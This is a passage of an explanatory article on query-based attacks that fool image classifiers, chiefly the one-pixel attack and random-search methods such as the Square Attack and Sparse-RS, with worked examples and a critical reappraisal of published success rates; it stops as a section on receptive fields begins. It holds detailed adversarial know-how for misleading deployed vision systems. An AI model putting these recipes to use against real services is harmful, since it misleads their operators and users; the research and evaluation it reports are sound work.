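# The Square Attack and the one-pixel attack: fooling image classifiers by search, and what the perturbations show

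## How a classifier can be attacked without its gradients

The one-pixel attack and the Square Attack are methods for making an image classifier err. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories such as "dog" or "truck". Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, altered a single pixel of a photograph and searched for the position and colour that would change the classifier's answer. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, altered square patches of the picture, one after another. With either method, an attacker doesn't need to know what is inside the network, and instead submits an altered picture, reads the numbers the classifier returns, and keeps the alterations that help.

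Most attacks on classifiers need gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two research groups with independently finding an effective way to fool neural networks in 2013. Both groups used gradients computed from the network's internals. The search methods came later and do not use gradients.

### Perturbations and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image in the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function $f$ that turns the list $x$ into $K$ scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The scores are often probabilities that add up to 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, has 1,000.

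A perturbation is the change added to an image, pixel by pixel. If a classifier correctly labels an image $x$ as class $y$, Andriushchenko and colleagues count an altered image $\hat{x}$ as an adversarial example when it meets three conditions: some class other than $y$ has the highest score, the perturbation $\hat{x} - x$ stays within a size limit $\epsilon$, and every value of $\hat{x}$ lies between 0 and 1, as a valid image requires. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

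Without the size limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the dog with a photograph of a truck. The limit is the perturbation budget, and there are several ways to measure it. Take a toy image of four grey pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80), and two perturbations of it:

| Perturbation | Largest single change ($l_\infty$) | Overall length ($l_2$) | Pixels changed ($l_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
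| (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4 |
| (0, 0.40, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The $l_2$ length of a perturbation is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An $l_\infty$ budget of 0.05 allows the first perturbation but not the second, while an $l_0$ budget of one pixel does the reverse. With an $l_2$ budget of 0.06, the attacker can change four pixels by 0.03 each or one pixel by 0.06. The attacker can therefore change fewer pixels in exchange for changing each one more, which an $l_\infty$ budget does not allow.

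All of these approximate a condition that is harder to write down, that a person would still see the same object. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the $l_\infty$ budget and acknowledged that fuller notions of perceptual similarity remained to be found. Su and colleagues argued for counting changed pixels because changing fewer pixels leaves less to notice. But they put no limit on how much the chosen pixel may change, so a successful one-pixel perturbation can be a clearly visible bright dot. In a colour image, setting all three of a pixel's colour values still counts as changing one pixel.

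### What backpropagation gives an attacker

Training a network and attacking it both use a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss that training lowers. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list with one entry for every pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases slightly while the others stay fixed. An attacker who has the gradient can therefore tell whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss.

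Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the whole list in one go. A survey, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), works through a function small enough to follow by hand, which can stand in here for a network with two inputs:

$$y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2, \quad \text{at } x_1 = 2,\ x_2 = 5.$$

A forward pass computes the pieces in order and stores them. Here ln 2 is 0.693, the product is 10, sin 5 is −0.959, and $y$ comes to 11.652. A backward pass then starts from $y$ and applies the chain rule to one stored piece after another. The input $x_1$ affects $y$ through the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and through the product, with slope 5, so its total slope is 5.5. The input $x_2$ affects $y$ through the product, with slope 2, and through the sine term, with slope −0.284, for a total of 1.716. One backward pass gives both totals, and one would still be enough if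 there were 3,072 inputs instead of two.

By the survey's figures, computing a gradient typically takes only two to three times as many operations as evaluating the function once, and always less than six times as many. A textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), puts the multiple at about four to five. The computer also has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass in memory, and whoever runs the backward pass needs the whole network, including its weights.

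With the gradient in hand, the simplest attack takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with many small ones and called the result the basic iterative method, or BIM:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \,\}$$

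Here $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\nabla_x J$ its gradient with respect to the image, and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its steepness. Clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range.

On the toy image, suppose the gradient is (0.8, −2.1, 0.1, −0.4), the step is 0.01 and the budget is 0.03. The first step gives (0.21, 0.49, 0.51, 0.79). The attack then computes the gradient at the new image and steps again. If the signs stay the same, the perturbation after the third step is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03), the first row of the table above, and clipping prevents further movement.

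Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, and their rule gives ten steps for a budget of 8. They tested both these small steps and a single large step on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The single step halved their classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget, 2. At moderate budgets, the small steps lowered accuracy more than the single step did, because they found finer perturbations that left the picture intact.

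Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a more general name for the same loop. "Projection" means moving back to the nearest point the budget allows, which for the $l_\infty$ budget is clipping. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points inside the budget and used them to study how well the method works. For each of five images, they restarted PGD 100,000 times. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were very close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They granted that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find, and their experiment can hardly rule these out because it used only gradient ascent.

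### What the attacker is allowed to see

The last few paragraphs assume what NIST calls white-box access, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. Designers often assume this access to test a system against the worst case. An outsider attacking a commercial service usually has much less access. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the classifier's output. Each submitted image is a query and requires the classifier to run one forward pass. NIST also recognises grey-box cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

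Black-box access can be score-based, where each query returns the score of every class, or label-only (also called decision-based), where it returns only the winning class. The difference is large in practice, because an attacker who sees the score for "dog" fall from 0.62 to 0.55 can build on that change, whereas the label "dog" stays the same. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe score-based attacks as typically more successful and needing fewer queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states that label-only attacks often need tens of thousands of queries. The one-pixel attack and the Square Attack both need scores.

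An outsider can also train a substitute network, attack it with backpropagation, and try the resulting image on the real target, which it often fools. This transfer attack still uses gradients, but they come from the substitute network.

### One step of random search

Score-based attacks need a number to push on, and the scores supply one directly. The margin loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

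$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

While this loss is positive, the classifier is right. Once it falls below zero, another class scores higher than the correct one, and the image is an adversarial example. The attacker therefore tries to lower this loss, whereas BIM raises the cross-entropy. The convention varies between papers, but the goal is the same. Javeri and colleagues define the loss as the gap between the two highest scores, which gives the same number as long as the classifier still gets the image right.

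Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a photograph of a dog these invented scores: dog 0.62, wolf 0.30, cat 0.08. The margin between dog and wolf is 0.32. Random search adds a random change to the image, trims the result to fit the perturbation budget, and queries the classifier once with it.

Suppose the classifier returns dog 0.60, wolf 0.21, cat 0.19. The margin has risen to 0.39, so the attack discards the change, even though the score for "dog" went down. The change moved probability from wolf to cat, which widened the gap between dog and the next-highest class. An attack that tracked only the score for the correct class would have kept the change.

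The next random change gives dog 0.55, wolf 0.38, cat 0.07. The margin is 0.17, lower than 0.32, so the attack keeps the change. It then modifies this new image, keeping a further change only if the margin falls below 0.17. If a later change gives dog 0.43, wolf 0.49, cat 0.08, the margin is −0.06 and the attack stops, because the classifier now labels the image "wolf".

The loop never computes a gradient, and it uses only whether a proposal improved the margin, not by how much. It would therefore run just as well on a network that has no usable gradient. Each accepted change stays in place and the next one builds on it, unlike in a search that adds random perturbations to the original image until one works.

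Andriushchenko and colleagues credit random search to the engineer L. A. Rastrigin in 1963. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, had already proposed a random method for tuning systems with many parameters and described a device that carried it out. The original search draws each step uniformly from a sphere of fixed radius around the current point. Later variants differ mainly in how they draw the step, which matters a great deal when the space has thousands of dimensions and most directions have almost no effect.

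### Estimating, searching, breeding

Random search is one of several ways to attack without backpropagation, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The most direct substitute is to estimate the gradient from queries and then proceed as in PGD. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount $h$, measures the change in the loss, and divides it by $h$. In the two-input function above, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 raises $y$ by 0.05499, which gives a slope of 5.499 against the true 5.5. The estimate is good, but each input needs its own extra evaluation. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts 120,001 queries to estimate the gradient for a single step, or 240,000 if the attacker nudges each value both up and down for a more stable result.

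*ZOO* (2017), an early attack of this kind, used the up-and-down version and kept the cost bearable by descending along randomly chosen coordinates instead of the full gradient. Its estimates were rough and it succeeded anyway. Later methods nudge all pixels at once along $m$ random directions $u_i$ and average what they learn:

$$\hat{\nabla} L(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

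where $\mu$ is the size of the nudge. This takes $m + 1$ queries for one noisy gradient, whatever the number of pixels. A directly estimated gradient is still a gradient, however, and so it can inherit the weakness of one. Some networks have gradients that lead attackers astray, a defect known as gradient masking, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that it hampers attacks built on finite differences as well as those built on backpropagation.

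In random search, every query tests a candidate that might itself be the adversarial example, whereas a gradient estimator uses most of its queries only to measure how small changes to the image affect the classifier's output. The drawback of random search is that a rejected candidate uses a query just as an accepted one does, but provides almost no information.

Population search keeps many candidates at once instead of a single current best. It combines old candidates to make new ones, and old and new compete for a place in the next round. Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a variant in which a new candidate has to beat only its own parent. A mediocre candidate can therefore survive for many rounds alongside much better ones, which cannot happen in random search. This variety is meant to keep the search from settling too early on a poor solution. That is a real risk in a one-pixel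 attack, because the attacker cannot make up for a badly chosen pixel by changing a second one.

The distinction between gradient estimation and random search is not always clear. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the SignHunter attack as estimating the signs of the gradient, but SignHunter flips blocks of the perturbation between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ and keeps each flip that helps, which is very nearly the acceptance rule of random search. Terminology also varies. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) calls score-based attacks in general "zeroth-order optimization", while Javeri and colleagues use that phrase only for gradient estimation and treat random search as a separate category.

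Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, use a coarser classification. They call BIM and two related attacks "gradient-based" and group the Square Attack and the one-pixel attack as "search-based". This grouping is right about access, since both attacks read scores and neither uses gradients, but the two algorithms differ. The Square Attack is random search in the strict sense. It keeps one current image, tries one random change at a time, and accepts a change only when the loss falls. The one-pixel attack searches with a population of candidates, using differential evolution.

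## The one-pixel attack

An attacker who can change only one pixel chooses its position and its new colour. Su and colleagues write that choice as five numbers: the column $x$, the row $y$, and the pixel's new red, green and blue values. Any such list is a candidate, and testing it takes one query.

### The search

Each candidate's score depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, a better candidate gives a higher probability to the class the attacker wants. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Su and colleagues looked for the lowest probability of the correct class. This measure is cruder than the margin loss because it doesn't account for how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

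The search begins with 400 random candidates. Their positions are uniform over the image, and their colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of these values fall below 0 or above 255. If the program clips those values to the valid range, the first population will contain many pixels with colour channels fully off or fully on.

Differential evolution then produces a new candidate, the child, to challenge each of the 400 existing ones, the parents. The child's five numbers come from three randomly chosen members of the population, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$:

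$$\text{child} = r_1 + F\,(r_2 - r_3), \qquad F = 0.5$$

Each step starts at $r_1$, the difference between $r_2$ and $r_3$ sets its direction and size, and $F$ halves it. The steps are large while the candidates are scattered across the image, so the children land far apart. The steps shrink as the candidates gather around a few promising pixels. Each child competes only with its parent, and the better of the two enters the next generation. Many versions of differential evolution also copy some of the parent's numbers into the child, which is called crossover. Su and colleagues left this out, so the parent serves only as the child's competitor.

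The search runs for at most 100 generations. It stops sooner if the target class's probability exceeds 50% in a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, or if the correct class's probability falls below 5% on ImageNet.

Su and colleagues call their recipe "the usual DE formula", but their paper has a plus sign where the formula above has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint. If the population had gathered around column 20 of a 32-column image, the plus sign would put the next child near column 20 + 0.5 × (20 + 20) = 40, outside the image, while the minus sign would keep it near column 20.

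### One generation by hand

Here is one generation with invented scores and a population of four instead of 400. The attack is untargeted, and the unaltered photograph scores 0.62 for "dog".

| Parent | Its five numbers | "Dog" score | Recipe for the child | The child's five numbers | "Dog" score | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 12, 200, 40, 60) | 0.60 | B + 0.5 (C − D) | (19, 10, 255, 250, 40) | 0.41 | child |
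| B | (20, 8, 250, 240, 30) | 0.48 | C + 0.5 (A − D) | (11, 19, 175, 90, 140) | 0.59 | parent |
| C | (14, 22, 90, 120, 200) | 0.61 | D + 0.5 (B − A) | (21, 16, 55, 200, 165) | 0.60 | child |
| D | (16, 18, 30, 100, 180) | 0.57 | A + 0.5 (B − C) | (13, 5, 255, 100, 0) | 0.58 | parent |

A's child starts from C minus D, which is (−2, 4, 60, 20, 20). Adding half of that, (−1, 2, 30, 10, 10), to B gives (19, 10, 280, 250, 40), and clipping lowers the red value to 255. The same steps produce the other three children, using only members of the old population.

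A's child is now the best candidate and replaces A, although its position and colour come mostly from B. C's child scores 0.60, which is worse than B or D, but it is compared only with C. It is better than C, so it stays in the population and can supply differences for later steps. The lowest score has fallen from 0.48 to 0.41 after eight queries, four for the first candidates and four for their children.

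A full-size generation takes 400 queries, so 100 generations take 40,000. Su and colleagues report shorter runs on CIFAR-10, averaging 12,400, 16,000 and 20,000 queries for three networks, or 31, 40 and 50 generations. On ImageNet the average was 25,600 queries.

Averaging and subtracting positions makes sense only if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects. If their effects were unrelated, moving one column to the left would be no better than jumping to a random position. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) examined where the successful pixels lie, using the same search settings.

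### Success rates on two versions of CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and were the dominant type of image classifier in the 2010s. They ran the attack on two sets of test images, and the results differed greatly between the two. The table gives untargeted success rates, along with a baseline that changes random pixels.

| Network | Kaggle images | Original test images | Random pixels, Kaggle images |
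|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 15.57% |

The figure in the paper's abstract, 68.36%, is the average of the first column. The average of the second column is 29.7%.

The first set is a 300,000-image version of the CIFAR-10 test set from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Su and colleagues inspected the images and found some that were duplicated, rotated, clipped or blurred, and some with a few random bad pixels already added. Nobody has published how these alterations were made. Su and colleagues chose the set because it resembles the noisy images found in practice. They suggest that the attack was harder on the clean original images because the networks classified those more accurately and confidently.

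On the original test set, the researchers attacked only images that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they attacked every image in the sample and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. Changing the label of an image that the network had already misclassified could therefore count as a success, even if the new label was correct. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* counts only attacks on correctly classified images.

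Misclassified images can explain only part of the gap. The all convolutional network was 86.94% accurate, so if that figure holds for the sample, about 13% of the images were misclassified. Even if the attack changed the label of every one of them, it would have had to fool about 64% of the correctly classified images to reach 68.71% overall, nearly three times its rate on the original set. Most of the gap must come from the altered pictures themselves, or from networks that were less sure of them. Su and colleagues also made small changes to two of the networks between the experiments, but they report none for VGG16, whose rate also halved.

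For the Kaggle rates, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. This gives the attack nine chances and up to 360,000 queries per image. Counting success this way made little difference on the original test set, where it gave untargeted rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to those from direct untargeted attacks. However, the nine attacks in that comparison used a smaller search, with 300 candidates and 50 generations.

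Su and colleagues say that they attacked 500 Kaggle images per network, but none of the three Kaggle rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 500. For example, 68.71% of 500 is 343.55. All three direct rates on the original set do correspond to whole numbers out of 500 (113, 176 and 157 images). The Kaggle rates must have a different denominator, which Su and colleagues do not explain.

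The Kaggle figure is nevertheless the one that spread. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), an early survey, reported that the attack succeeded on 70.97% of images, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong label. These numbers apparently came from an earlier version of the one-pixel paper; the later version gives the average confidence as 73.22%. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) repeats the Kaggle rates, with a slightly different figure for Network in Network, and omits the original test set. A reader of either survey would conclude that one pixel is enough for most CIFAR-10 images. Su and colleagues draw the same conclusion in the caption of a comparison that lists 35.20% and 31.40% for their method. On clean, correctly classified images, one pixel fooled their networks about three times in ten.

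Making a classifier output a specific wrong label is much harder than making it output any wrong label. Targeted attacks succeeded 17 to 23% of the time on the Kaggle images and 3.6 to 6.0% of the time on the original ones. Some pairs of classes were far easier than others. The attack often changed the label from cat to dog but rarely from cat to car.

The ImageNet result comes from one network, AlexNet, and 150 images resized to 227 by 227 pixels. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of them, or about 24 images. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. The winning wrong class had an average probability of only 22.91%. Su and colleagues attribute this to the cruder fitness measure, which rewarded lowering the probability of the correct class but not raising that of any particular wrong class.

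### Whether evolution is needed

The random baseline in the table above was meant to show that evolution helps. For each image, Su and colleagues changed one random pixel to a random colour, undid the change and tried again. They report repeating this 100 times per image, but in the next paragraph they write that both methods used the same number of evaluations, 80,000. The number of tries per image cannot be both 100 and 80,000, and what the comparison shows depends on which is correct.

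If a fraction $p$ of all possible one-pixel changes fools the network on a given image, then $n$ random tries succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, 100 tries succeed 63% of the time, and 80,000 tries are almost certain to. A search of 80,000 tries would visit each of the 1,024 positions about 78 times, with a new colour each time. Such a search seems unlikely to fail on nearly half of the VGG16 images when differential evolution succeeded with about 20,000 queries, so the results fit a search of 100 tries much better.

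But then the baseline is a weak comparison, because it tried only 100 pixels per image, while the first generation of differential evolution alone tries 400 random pixels. The 19 to 48 percentage point advantage of differential evolution could come from evolution or from trying more pixels, and the experiment cannot separate the two. If the figure of 100 is right, trying that many random pixels was enough to change the label on half of the Kaggle images for the all convolutional network, which may be the more surprising result.

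A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take $256^3$ colours, or about 16.8 million. That makes about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, far too many to test. If each colour channel is limited to 0 or 255, only eight colours remain (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta), known as the corners of the colour cube. This leaves 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 candidates. An attacker could test all of them with fewer queries than the 12,400 to 20,000 that differential evolution used on average.

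The published averages suggest, but do not prove, that the successful colours mostly lay at or near the corners of the cube. The shortcut would fail if most lay in the interior. In Su and colleagues' attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks, the successful pixels differed from the originals by an average of 123, 133 and 145 per channel, out of a possible 255. A channel set to 0 or 255 with equal chance changes by 127.5 on average, whatever its starting value. One set to a uniformly random value changes by less, down to about 64 if it starts in the middle.

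Croce and Hein (2019) carry out the full search in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, CornerSearch, first tests every one-pixel change to a corner colour and stops if any changes the label. Otherwise, it ranks the changes by how far each moved the classifier towards another class, then tries random combinations of the top 100, favouring the highest-ranked. It starts with pairs of pixels and adds more as needed. The tests in each batch don't depend on each other's results, so the attacker can send them to the network together.

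On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, CornerSearch fooled a Network in Network on 99.56% of those it had classified correctly. The median number of changed pixels was two, so a single corner-coloured pixel could have been enough for at most about half of the images. That is compatible with the 35.20% one-pixel success rate that Su and colleagues found with evolution on the same type of network. Most of the other images needed only two or three changed pixels, which CornerSearch found without evolution. Su and colleagues also saw a steep rise on the Kaggle images, where changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on the all convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53%.

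Evolutionary search is unnecessary for changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. A full search of the corner colours takes fewer queries and always finds a successful one if it exists. If the full search fails, no corner colour works, whereas a failed evolutionary run may have missed one. An intermediate colour might still succeed where all eight corners fail, and nobody has measured how often that happens. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) presents OPPSLA, a system that saves queries by generating small programs to steer the search. These programs often need at most a tenth as many queries as earlier one-pixel attacks, and a program made for one classifier also works on others.

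### One pixel on ImageNet

The full search needs more queries as images grow. At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, there are 50,176 positions and 401,408 corner candidates. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) point out in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* that a full search is the better choice only when the attacker can make that many queries. With fewer queries, the method of choosing candidates matters, and they compared several methods on the same task.

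They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images, allowing 10,000 queries per image for Inception v3 and VGG-16, and 40,000 for AlexNet to match the original experiment. Besides differential evolution, they tried consensus-based optimisation, which also keeps a population but pulls its members towards a weighted average of their positions while adding random noise. They also tried the natural evolution strategy, which estimates a gradient from random samples, and the simplest method, random search with a single current candidate.

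| Search method | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Random search, one candidate | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Natural evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

The AlexNet result is a good replication, at 15.4% from 1,000 images compared with the original 16.04% from 150. The comparison of search methods also supports Su and colleagues' reason for using a population. The two population methods found successful pixels about twice as often as single-candidate random search, and more than twice as often on AlexNet, though differential evolution had no advantage over the other population method. Gradient estimation did worst. Roith and colleagues note that the loss has little structure when only one pixel may change, which leaves a gradient estimate with little to follow.

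Attacks that succeeded tended to do so early. Half of the successful runs of differential evolution needed no more than 503 queries on Inception v3, 386 on VGG-16 and 785 on AlexNet. Most of the other runs used their whole query allowance and found nothing. This suggests that vulnerable images usually have many vulnerable pixels or colours, while the rest have very few or none. The success rates are still lower limits, because 10,000 queries cover at most 2.5% of the corner candidates.

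### From one pixel to a few dozen

Most research on sparse attacks, which change a small number of pixels by any amount, now allows more than one pixel. An attacker changing 50 pixels in an ImageNet photograph has more than $10^{170}$ ways to choose their positions alone. Trying every combination is impossible, so the attacker has to build up a good one gradually.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses random search to choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. The attacker fixes the number of pixels, say 50, picks that many positions at random and gives each a random corner colour. At every step, the attack restores some of these pixels to their original colours and gives the same number of new ones random corner colours. It then queries the classifier once, keeping the new set if the margin loss falls and returning to the old one otherwise. Early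 steps swap many pixels and later ones only a few, just as a gradient method shortens its steps as it nears a solution.

Pixel swapping is effective because progress can accumulate from step to step. If the current set has 50 pixels and a step swaps ten of them, the other 40 preserve the progress made so far. With a budget of one pixel, each step would replace the only pixel with a random one, so no progress would carry over, and the method would reduce to the random baseline of Su and colleagues with corner colours.

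Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on 500 ImageNet images, allowing 10,000 queries per image. With 50 changed pixels, 0.1% of the image, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. These figures include the images that the networks got wrong without any attack. CornerSearch reached 82.0% on VGG-16 and 72.0% on ResNet-50 on a subset of 100 images, with 600,000 queries per image. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image that the network had classified correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

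A version of PGD adapted to limit the number of changed pixels did no better, although it used backpropagation and had full access to the weights. It reached 87.0% on VGG-16 and 81.2% on ResNet-50. Croce and colleagues' explanation is that a pixel is either among the chosen 50 or not. A gradient describes the effect of small, continuous changes, but choosing a set of pixels is a discrete change. PGD is a reliable test under the $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ budgets, but under an $l_0$ budget it can make a network look safer than it is.

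*BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) shrinks the search space further. The attack, BruSLe for short, draws one random corner colour for each position at the start and never changes it. Each position therefore has one possible colour, compared with eight in Sparse-RS, and the search only has to choose which pixels to change. This would be a serious handicap for a one-pixel attack, since the single vulnerable pixel might have drawn the wrong colour. When the attack can change dozens of pixels, chosen from tens of thousands, enough positions will have drawn a useful colour.

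Unlike Sparse-RS, BruSLe also keeps a running estimate of each pixel's influence, based on how often the loss rose when the attack switched that pixel off. The less influence a pixel has, the more likely the attack is to replace it with a new one. Vo and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of a bird in which three pixels have been changed. Replacing one of them cuts the loss from 4.8 to 1.9. Over the following rounds, the attack estimates that another pixel has the most influence and keeps it. A further replacement then brings the loss to 0.6, and the label changes to "dog". When choosing new pixels, BruSLe also favours positions where the preset colour differs strongly from the original.

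*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) returned to systematic search. The attack visits one pixel at a time, tests all eight combinations of raising or lowering its three channels as far as allowed, and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. It keeps earlier changes as it moves to the next pixel. A full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, the same number as a full corner search for a one-pixel attack, but GreedyPixel rarely needs a full pass because it visits the most promising pixels first. It ranks them by running backpropagation on a substitute network, so it combines search with a transfer attack.

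Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with BruSLe on 1,000 images from each dataset. GreedyPixel makes eight queries for every pixel it visits, so dividing its average query count by eight gives an upper limit on the average number of pixels it changed.

| Attack | Network and images | Success rate | Average queries | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BruSLe | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 367 | 10 |
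| GreedyPixel | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 318 | up to about 40 on average |
| BruSLe | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0% | 913 | 50 |
| GreedyPixel | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.9% | 980 | up to about 123 on average |

GreedyPixel's small lead in success rate may therefore be partly due to a looser limit on pixels. However, its perturbations scored as less visible on standard measures of image similarity. Both attacks need far less computation than the original one-pixel search, but they solve an easier problem because they can change more pixels.

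None of these three methods uses a population of competing candidates, but *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) describes a population-based attack that had a higher success rate than Sparse-RS while changing fewer pixels. Its random changes are modelled on mutation and crossover. This result and the ImageNet rerun by Roith and colleagues indicate that population-based attacks remain competitive wherever a full search would take too much computation. Evolution is also still the usual choice in work on the single pixel. Menn and colleagues, for example, used the one-pixel attack as one source of perturbations for their averages.

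### How vulnerable current networks are

Changing one pixel fooled ordinary convolutional networks on about 30% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures in the original experiments, and on 7 to 15% of ImageNet pictures in the rerun. Changing a few dozen pixels fools them on nearly every image. Resolution accounts for much of the difference between the datasets. CornerSearch needed a median of two pixels out of 1,024 (0.2%) on CIFAR-10, and 50 out of 50,176 (0.1%) on a simplified version of ImageNet, so the larger pictures did not require changing a larger share of their pixels.

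However, most of these networks are old. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies selected from a search of the literature up to February 2026. Nearly all of them attacked convolutional networks, many on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. The reviewers rated the data as highly diverse in only four studies. Differential evolution was the most common search method, but Morshed and colleagues caution that this reflects its popularity. The studies differ too much in networks, images and rules for counting success for their success rates to be used to rank the methods.

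The same caution applies to the most alarming figures in the review. One study changed a single pixel in small patches of breast tissue, and in 91% of cases a classifier became less confident that the patch showed dividing cells, a sign of cancer. One pixel matters much more in a small patch than in a full-size photograph. The review's abstract claims that one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification", and its text repeats the 68% success rate for CIFAR-10. Neither statement fits the success rates of 22.60 to 35.20% on the original test set.

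The largest gap concerns vision transformers, a newer type of network that many current systems use to process images. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then exchange information. A common version divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 256 pixels each. Changing one pixel at first affects only one token, and the other 255 pixels in its patch may dilute the effect. But the next layer can spread that effect to every other token, so we can't tell from the design alone whether the network is safer.

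Morshed and colleagues found very little work on one-pixel attacks against vision transformers, and virtually none with standardised measurements. They add that this lack of evidence should not count for or against the newer designs. Attacks that change more pixels can fool vision transformers, though they may need to change somewhat more pixels than on convolutional networks. In a targeted attack on one photograph, Vo and colleagues' BruSLe made ResNet-50 classify a minibus as a warplane by changing 80 pixels, but needed 220 on a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues also report high success rates on a vision transformer when many pixels are changed.

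A simple way to measure the one-pixel attack directly would be to test every position and corner colour on 100 ImageNet photographs, which would take about 40 million forward passes per network. This exhaustive search would give an exact success rate for corner colours and allow a like-for-like comparison between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

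## How one changed pixel affects the whole network

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su, two of the three researchers behind the original attack, examined how a change to one pixel gets through dozens of layers and alters the network's answer. One-pixel perturbations suit such a study because the researcher knows exactly where the disturbance begins. When a perturbation changes every pixel, the effects mix within the first few layers and are hard to separate.

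### Receptive fields and propagation maps

A filter in a convolutional layer takes a small window of its input, say 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products. Sliding the filter across the input gives a grid of these sums, called a feature map, and each filter in the layer produces its own. The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the part of the picture that can influence it.

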